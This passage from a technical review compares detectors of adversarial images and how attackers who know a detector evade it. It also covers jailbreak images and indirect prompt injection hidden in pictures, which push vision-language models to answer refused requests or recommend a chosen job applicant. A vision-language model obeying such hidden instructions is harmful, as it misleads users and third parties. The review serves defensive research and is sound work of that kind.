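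This one image shows that T responds to fine detail rather than to the size of the change, and that both attacks added a lot of fine detail to this picture. It can't give a detection rate or a false positive rate. In use, the detector has no clean original for comparison, so what matters is how much T varies between clean photographs. Suppose each attack adds the same amount to T in two invented photographs as it did in the peppers:

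| Photograph | Clean | After PGD | After FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky (invented) | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.073 |
| Peppers (measured) | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.094 |
| Gravel (invented) | 0.150 | 0.172 | 0.221 |

The attacks raise T for the sky to 12 and 36 times its clean value, but any threshold that classifies clean gravel correctly misses every attack on the sky and the peppers. A detector needs at least one more feature to account for texture, as in the earlier example with features a and b.

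T also falls quickly as epsilon decreases, because the differences are squared. The same FGSM pattern at an epsilon of 2 would raise T for the peppers by only about 5%. At the average size of Rony and colleagues' DDN perturbations, the rise would be well under 1%.

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, tested a similar ratio on many more images. They divided the energy in an image's high frequencies by that in its low frequencies, and used the result to detect images designed to manipulate a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. The AUC was only 0.65 to 0.67. Adding a second statistic, which measures how evenly the image's content is spread over all frequencies, raised it to about 0.87. The attacks differed from Corbino's, but the result supports the suspicion that one ratio is not enough to detect adversarial images.

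### Fifty-one features

*FeatureLens*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), uses 51 features:

| Kind | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 9 | Shares of low, middle and high frequencies, and the shape of the spectrum |
| Gradient | 39 | Average, spread and entropy of the gradients, plus a 36-bin count of their directions |
| Edge and texture | 2 | How much of the image is edges, and how strongly it responds to texture filters |
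| Distance from clean images | 1 | How far the image lies from a reference set of clean ones |

Yang and colleagues trained three small classifiers on these features: a support vector machine, a neural network with two hidden layers, and XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. For each attack, they used 3,000 clean and 3,000 attacked images. Besides FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, they used DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet.

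In matched tests, XGBoost's accuracy was between 99.5% and 99.85% on all four. In transfer tests, the lowest accuracy for any of the three classifiers was 86.2%, for the neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUC on that test was 0.992, so it ranked the images almost perfectly but had a badly placed threshold, which is much easier to fix than statistics that don't separate adversarial images from clean ones.

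The most useful features were the share of middle frequencies, the entropy of the spectrum, and one of the 36 direction counts. Dropping the 14 least important features reduced performance by about 5%.

The result for Carlini-Wagner is surprisingly good. The attack is usually subtle, and nearly all of the 51 features are summaries of the whole picture that vary widely between clean photographs. Yang and colleagues may have used a stronger version of the attack, or the attacked images may have kept fractional pixel values, which would make them easier to detect. In smooth parts of an 8-bit picture, the gradients have small whole-number components, so they can point in only a limited set of directions. Fractional values would move some gradients to other bins, which might explain why a single direction was so informative.

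Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that clean and attacked images are linearly separable. They take the features of one image and of its attacked version, and draw a boundary halfway between them. This works for any two points that differ, but every pair gets its own boundary. A detector needs one boundary that works for all images, and feature a in the earlier example had no such boundary.

FeatureLens did better than two detectors that examine how the classifier behaves, but Yang and colleagues did not compare it with SPAM or SRM. Their results therefore show that 51 features can be enough for these datasets, without showing what SRM would have scored on them.

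### The nearest thing to a comparison with SRM

*Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) compares its detector with others, including Liu and colleagues' SRM detector. The new detector describes an image with Krawtchouk polynomials, which behave like waves concentrated in one part of the picture. This gives some information about both where a change is and how fine it is. The detector adds up the coefficients within each frequency band and passes the sums to a support vector machine.

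Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 96% for their detector and 68% for SRM when the test attack differed from the training attack. But they took the SRM figure from earlier literature and measured their own on MNIST with a different set of attacks. MNIST would also be a poor test for SRM, because its images are only 28 by 28 pixels.

Their other experiments are more informative about the risks of simple statistics. They trained the detector on photographs of faces, then tested it on ImageNet with a universal perturbation, meaning one fixed pattern added to every image. Their recall and precision figures imply these false positive rates:

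| Face collection used in training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Clean ImageNet images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MEDS | 79.9% | 35% |
| PubFig | 77.2% | 45% |
| Multi-PIE | 58.8% | 82% |

The detector still caught at least 95% of the attacked images, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. Face pictures are less varied than ImageNet photographs, so the detector probably mistook ordinary texture for an attack. A detector trained on ImageNet, however, was above 99% accurate on faces. SPAM and SRM might have the same weakness.

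### An attack that lowers the high frequencies

A super-resolution model enlarges a small picture and fills in plausible detail. Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, studied models whose weights an attacker has altered so that the enlarged picture looks right to a person but fools a classifier. In their example, the classifier labels a war plane as a trailer truck. The user supplies a clean picture, and the altered model adds the perturbation.

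Reid and colleagues' detector computes the power of the enlarged image at each frequency, averages it over all directions, and gives XGBoost the result as 256 numbers. They attacked three super-resolution models, called SRCNN, EDSR and SwinIR. These are the results when the detector had trained on the same model, and when it had trained only on the other two:

| Tested on | Accuracy, same model | Accuracy, other two models | AUC, other two models |
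|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 97.0% | 96.6% | 0.999 |
| SwinIR | 96.2% | 86.4% | 0.936 |
| SRCNN | 84.5% | 50.0% | 0.564 |

On SRCNN, the detector trained on the other two models labelled every adversarial image as clean. The attacks on EDSR and SwinIR greatly increase the power at the highest frequencies of the spectra, so the detector learned to treat an increase as a sign of an attack. The attack on SRCNN slightly reduces the power at most of those frequencies. A better threshold would help little here, unlike with FeatureLens's worst result, because an AUC of 0.564 means that the scores barely separated adversarial images from clean ones.

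The same 256 features gave an accuracy of 85.6% on SRCNN after training on all three models, so the features themselves were not the problem. Using more features would not have reliably helped either. Another detector, which used the full frequency spectrum without averaging over directions, reached only 57.6% when SRCNN was missing from its training.

A detector that uses only a few statistics and assumes which way they move is especially likely to miss attacks that move them the other way. Corbino's detector flags an image only if T is too high, so it would miss an attack that smooths the image. Zhong and colleagues, citing earlier work on convolutional networks, expected attacks to reduce high-frequency energy instead, and each assumption can be right for particular attacks.

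### Two detectors that watch the classifier

Some recent detectors use statistics of the classifier's internal activity. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) describes one that works because compressing an image removes part of an attack. The defender needs the classifier and a copy retrained on images compressed with JPEG 2000.

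The detector judges one image at a time. It makes several copies of the image with different random noise and passes them through two networks, the second of which receives compressed images. For each network, it measures how closely the activity in the last layer before the output resembles that of each class. The score is the distance between the two lists of results. These lists should be largely similar for a clean image, but an attack should affect the first network more than the second.

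Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, and detected at least 97% of the images from each attack. The attacks include Square Attack, which works by random search, and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels. The detector can be built without any attacks, but the researchers chose its threshold so that every clean image passed and the results on adversarial images were still good. That choice partly explains the absence of false alarms, and a new set of clean images would give a fairer estimate of the false alarm rate.

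The classifier still correctly labeled about 63% of the CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM, yet the detector flagged all of them, so it must respond to the disturbance even when the attack fails. A test on clean photographs with ordinary camera noise would show whether it also responds to that noise.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of images, rather than a single image, could have come from the same source as a reference set of clean images. The method needs the classifier's internal features but no examples of attacks.

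One of its two statistics compares how widely the features are spread. With the similarity measure they use, the spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between two different images in it, and the statistic is

$$\mathrm{VD} = (V_{clean} - V_{batch})^2$$

If the average similarity is 0.3 among clean images and 0.5 in the batch, the spreads are 0.7 and 0.5, and VD is 0.04. For the other statistic, USAD adds random noise to each image and compares how the features change. To set the threshold, USAD mixes the batch with the reference images, splits them at random many times, and finds the value that only 5% of the splits exceed. A clean batch from the same source as the reference set then raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

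On CIFAR-10, USAD detected every batch of ten PGD images with an epsilon of 4 out of 255. Clean images in the batch make detection harder. These are the shares of 50-image batches that raised an alarm:

| Adversarial images in the batch | USAD | Spread statistic alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 35% | 78% |
| 0 | 3.8% | 6.0% |

If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, about 95% of such batches would contain none, and most alarms would be false. USAD is better suited to a burst of attacks from one source. An alarm doesn't identify the adversarial images, although Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the images by how much each contributed to the alarm. A harmless change, such as users uploading a new kind of photograph, could also trigger an alarm, because the test checks for any difference in these statistics.

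### The detectors side by side

The accuracy figures above come from different images, attacks and thresholds, so they can't rank the detectors. Their requirements are easier to compare:

| Detector | Image features | Training | Access to the classifier | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM, as tested by Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Bonnet and colleagues | 34,671 | Clean and attacked images | None | FGSM, IGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, EAD, DDN, SF |
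| Corbino | 1 | None; threshold from clean images | None | FGSM and PGD, on one image |
| Zhong and colleagues, Fourier score only | 2 | None; needs a threshold | None | Two kinds of attack on vision-language models |
| Yang and colleagues | 51 | Clean and attacked images | None | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DAmageNet, jailbreak images |
| Wang and colleagues | Depends on settings | Clean and attacked images | None | 13 attacks, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool |
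| Reid and colleagues | 256 | Clean and attacked images | None | Tampered weights in three super-resolution models |
| Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas | None; compares two networks | Second network, on compressed images | Internal features | FGSM, PGD, Square, DeepFool, EAD, Carlini-Wagner, JSMA |
| Zhou and colleagues | None; two statistics per batch | None; needs clean reference images | Internal features | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and others |

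(AutoAttack combines several attacks.)

Nothing in these studies shows that detecting strong attacks requires tens of thousands of features. A few dozen are probably enough for FGSM and PGD on photographs like those in the training set. But none of the smaller sets of image statistics has been tested on subtle attacks such as EAD, DDN and SF. SRM's lead over SPAM was largest on subtle attacks, so it would be risky to assume that 51 whole-image summaries can replace SRM for detecting them. A researcher could test this with fairly little effort by training SRM and FeatureLens on the same 8-bit images, with DDN among the attacks.

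### Images aimed at vision-language models

Two of these detectors have been tried on adversarial images aimed at vision-language models. Yang and colleagues tested FeatureLens on jailbreak images, whose perturbations are meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They used 500 clean and 500 attacked images at each strength and kept a fifth of them for testing:

| Epsilon, out of 255 | Accuracy | AUC |
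|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86.8% | 0.930 |
| 32 | 92.4% | 0.958 |
| 64 | 94.8% | 0.970 |
| No limit | 98.2% | 0.987 |

Larger perturbations were again easier to detect. But an epsilon of 16 is already large, and accuracy there was 86.8%, well below the 99.7% that XGBoost achieved on Carlini-Wagner. With about 200 test images, chance could shift that accuracy by around five points either way, not enough to explain the gap. Yang and colleagues describe both a new training set and a "pre-trained" detector, so it's unclear whether the detector was trained on jailbreak images.

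Zhong and colleagues' Fourier score had an AUC of 0.87 on jailbreak images for the model LLaVA-1.6. It did equally well on indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides an instruction in the image, for instance to make the model recommend a job applicant. The injection test had 300 malicious images but only 25 clean ones, so one false alarm would move the false positive rate by 4 percentage points. Each image came with 20 questions, but these add no evidence because the score depends only on the image.

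Their complete system reached an AUC of about 0.95 on both kinds of attack. It gives the Fourier score a weight of only 0.1 or 0.2. The remaining weight goes to a comparison of the image with 32 known malicious examples, made using the model's image encoder. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses no image statistics. Its detector measures how strongly a CLIP-type model, which matches pictures with text, associates the image with a fixed set of phrases.

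Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues compared their detectors with SPAM or SRM on these images. SPAM and SRM might do well on them, since a perturbation of 16 grey levels is far stronger than the ones SRM detected poorly.

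## Attackers who know the detector: claims, outcomes and theory

In the tests so far, the attackers tried to fool only the classifier. Secondary attacks try to fool the detector as well. Liu and colleagues claim that these attacks cannot be "directly performed" on their detector, because it uses hand-designed features and an FLD ensemble instead of a neural network. They say that how to attack it is an open problem.

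### Three things the claim could mean

Most attacks follow a gradient, and Liu and colleagues may mean that their detector has no useful one. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a pixel rises by a hundredth of a grey level, most SRM residuals stay in the same bin and the counts don't change. When a residual does cross into another bin, the counts jump, and the ensemble's votes also change in jumps. These jumps come from rounding and voting, not from the lack of a neural network, and a network with a rounding step would have them too. Yet a Fisher discriminant's weighted sum, before it becomes a vote, has a simpler gradient than any network.

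The claim could also mean that the gradient is hard to approximate. A step function, for example, is flat on every step, but its overall slope is easy to estimate. This kind of protection lasts only until someone finds a good enough approximation. Liu and colleagues mention in their introduction that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already overcome defences that rely on hiding gradients.

The strongest reading is that every permitted change that fools the classifier also sets off the detector, so no evading image exists. Only this would give lasting security, because it would hold against every search method, including future ones. Liu and colleagues' results rule it out for some photographs. ESRM missed 6.6% of the Carlini-Wagner images, even though that attack was not designed to evade it. If those images fooled VGG-16, as Carlini-Wagner images nearly always do, evading images exist for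 at least that share of the photographs. An attacker who searched for them would presumably find them for many more.

### Results against prepared attackers

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports an attack with a 98.8% success rate against a detector that used SPAM features, with its threshold set for 5% false positives. The attack succeeded on an image if the classifier gave it a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector did not flag it. No pixel value could change by more than 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 2.6 grey levels.

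Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the FLD ensemble in Liu and colleagues' detector with a small neural network, so they tested whether SPAM features can reliably reveal an attack, not whether the ensemble adds protection. They also didn't test SRM, ESPAM or ESRM. Their reason for leaving out SRM was that the more complex features bring only a marginal benefit, but this is hard to reconcile with SRM's 21-point lead over SPAM on Carlini-Wagner.

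In Bonnet and colleagues' study, SRNet's detection rate fell from 93.3% to 20.7% when the attacker prepared for steganalysis, while the average L2 norm of the perturbation grew from 84 to 232 grey levels. The share of attacks that fooled both the classifier and SRNet rose from 5.9% to 69.9%. SRNet had detected 93.5% of the FGSM attacks, whose perturbations were larger still, with an average norm of 286 grey levels. Where and how the pixels change therefore affects detection more than the total size of the change.

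The same study comes closer to testing Liu and colleagues' claim with SCRMQ1, the colour version of SRM, because that detector used a linear classifier rather than a neural network. Its detection rate fell from 81.2% to 3.8%. Since the threshold allowed 5% false positives, it flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of clean ones. *Forensics Through Stega Glasses* also concludes that techniques from steganography help an attacker avoid detectors derived from steganalysis.

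Bonnet and colleagues trained their detectors only on ordinary FGSM images and left retraining to future work. Retraining might recover much of the lost detection performance, since SRNet was designed to learn to detect steganographic changes from examples. But the attacker could then adapt again, so even a good result after retraining would not show that the detectors withstand attackers who know them.

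### Can the detector make evasion harder?

Chen and colleagues tested PACA, their two-stream network, against an attacker who knew both the classifier and the detector. The detector cut the attack's success rate from 77.8% to 7.0% on ImageNet and from 77.5% to 8.9% on Caltech-256. They don't state the denominator for these rates. The classifiers were right on 78% and 79% of the clean test images, respectively, so without the detector, the attack may have worked on nearly every image that the classifier had labelled correctly.

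This is better evidence than a test against an attacker who ignores the detector, but it covers only one modified version of one attack. A failed attack shows only that a particular search found nothing. The researchers who run such a test also designed the defence, so they have little incentive to keep improving the attack until it works. Bryniarski and colleagues found that attacks with two goals often fail because they overdo one at the expense of the other. That kind of failure is weak evidence of the detector's strength.

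Earlier detectors have often failed when outsiders re-tested them. Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found that many failed even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. Bryniarski and colleagues re-tested four detectors, including the one based on SPAM. By their account, the original papers reported attack success rates of 2% to 13%, and their own attacks raised these to between 83% and 100%. PACA's 7.0% is within the range first reported for those four detectors. PACA may hold up better than they did, but a test by its own designers can't show that. PACA is also a neural network, so its result doesn't support the idea that avoiding neural networks gives protection.

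Another reply is that evasion costs the attacker a larger perturbation. Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier*, measured this cost for detectors of manipulated images, such as photographs that someone has enlarged. Fully informed attackers beat the SPAM-based detectors on 99 to 100% of the images. They needed an average distortion of 0.264 to 0.476 grey levels per pixel against the most resistant detector, which combined three classifiers, but only 0.041 to 0.072 against an ordinary neural network. (These are root-mean-square values, and the higher figures are for images pushed well past the detector's threshold.)

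So Liu and colleagues may be right that hand-designed features are harder to evade than a network, at least on this task and with the 50-feature version of SPAM that Lorch and colleagues used. But an attacker can produce a root-mean-square change of 0.264 grey levels by changing 7% of the pixels by one level each, which nobody would notice. Forcing the attacker to make larger changes protects the defender only if something else limits or reveals them. Bonnet and colleagues' larger perturbations remained imperceptible to people and were much harder for the detectors to catch.

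The defender could also keep part of the detector secret. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) tested this on two kinds of manipulation, a contrast adjustment and a smoothing filter. Attackers always evaded detectors that used all 686 SPAM features. When the detector used 20 features chosen at random and the attackers didn't know which, their success rate fell to between 29% and 59%, depending on the manipulation and the strength of the attack. They knew everything else, including the training data. If the choice of features leaks, the defender can choose new ones.

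Two conditions made this defence's task easier. The attacker could not submit images to the detector and see the result, whereas anyone uploading to a website that rejects flagged images can see each decision. The manipulations were also so easy to detect with SPAM that 20 features missed at most 1.3% of them when there was no attack. On Carlini-Wagner images, Liu and colleagues' detector averaged only 69% accuracy with all 686 features, so a defender who kept just 20 would probably detect very little.

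*Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (2019) extends the idea to neural networks, but assumes that the attacker doesn't know that a secret selection exists. This puts the defender in a weaker position, because changing a key cannot restore that secrecy once it is lost. Hiding the details of SRNet or SCRMQ1 would also not have stopped Bonnet and colleagues' attack, which made no use of the detectors it evaded.

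### A robust detector would give a robust classifier

Tramèr's theorem helps to judge how plausible a strong claim about detection is. Take a detector that also labels the images it accepts. Let α be its error rate on clean images, counting rejections as errors. Let β be the share of images on which it is not robust up to distance ε, because it gets the clean image wrong or accepts an altered version with a wrong label. From this detector f_det, one can build a classifier f_clf that never rejects and satisfies

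$$R(f_{clf}) \le \alpha, \qquad R_{adv}^{\epsilon/2}(f_{clf}) \le \beta$$

Here R is the error rate on clean images, and R_adv is the share of images for which some altered version within ε/2 gets a wrong label. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.
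3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a photograph of a cat up to 8 grey levels per pixel, and an attacker changes each pixel by at most 4. If the detector accepts the altered image, the image's label must be "cat", because it is within 8 levels of the original. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches for an image within 4 levels of the altered one that the detector accepts. The search will find one, because the original photograph is in that region and the detector accepts it.

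The search may find a different image first. That image is within 4 levels of the altered one, which is within 4 levels of the original, so it is at most 8 levels from the original. The detector is robust up to that distance and has accepted the image, so the label must again be "cat". The new classifier can therefore fail only on photographs where the detector is not robust. The argument works for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, including L1, L2 and L∞.

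Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message. Similarly, a defence can detect adversarial changes about twice as large as those it can correct.

Nobody could run this classifier by trying every image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are up to 9^150,528 candidates, a number with about 144,000 digits. A more efficient search would still have to solve a very hard optimisation problem if the detector is complicated.

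The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into an equally impractical detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to another image within ε/2. Its accuracy on clean images is only as good as the original classifier's accuracy under attack, because it also rejects clean images near a class boundary.

### What follows for claims about detectors

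Tramèr argues that the classifier matters even though it is impractical, because constructing it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. A shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, and the difficulty is with new ones. Tramèr doesn't claim to have proved that extra computation can't help. But if a detector's results imply a far more robust classifier than anyone has built, either its designers have made a breakthrough without reporting it or the detector is less robust than it looks.

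Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best available at the time. One detector was claimed to reach 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

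Liu and colleagues' detector was not among the 14, but the same calculation can be applied to it. Tramèr gets a cautious estimate of robust accuracy by subtracting the detector's false-positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's own error rate from 100%. Against FGSM with an epsilon of 8 out of 255, ESRM had 0.7% false positives and 0.6% misses. If VGG-16 mislabels about 29% of clean ImageNet photographs, the combined system would have a robust accuracy of about 70%. If that held for every perturbation up to 8 grey levels, it would imply that a classifier with 70% robust accuracy at 4 levels exists. The real classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had 55% at 1 level and 30% at 5.

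Liu and colleagues' measurements can still be correct, because they describe the images that FGSM produces. The calculation shows how much more would be needed to prove that no evading image exists. The theorem applies to any detector, so replacing a neural network with an FLD ensemble doesn't avoid the difficulty.

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, or that an attacker can find the evading images quickly. It also allows detectors to be robust to perturbations twice as large as classifiers can withstand. Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, come close to that ratio. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector in Tramèr's comparison had 37% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.
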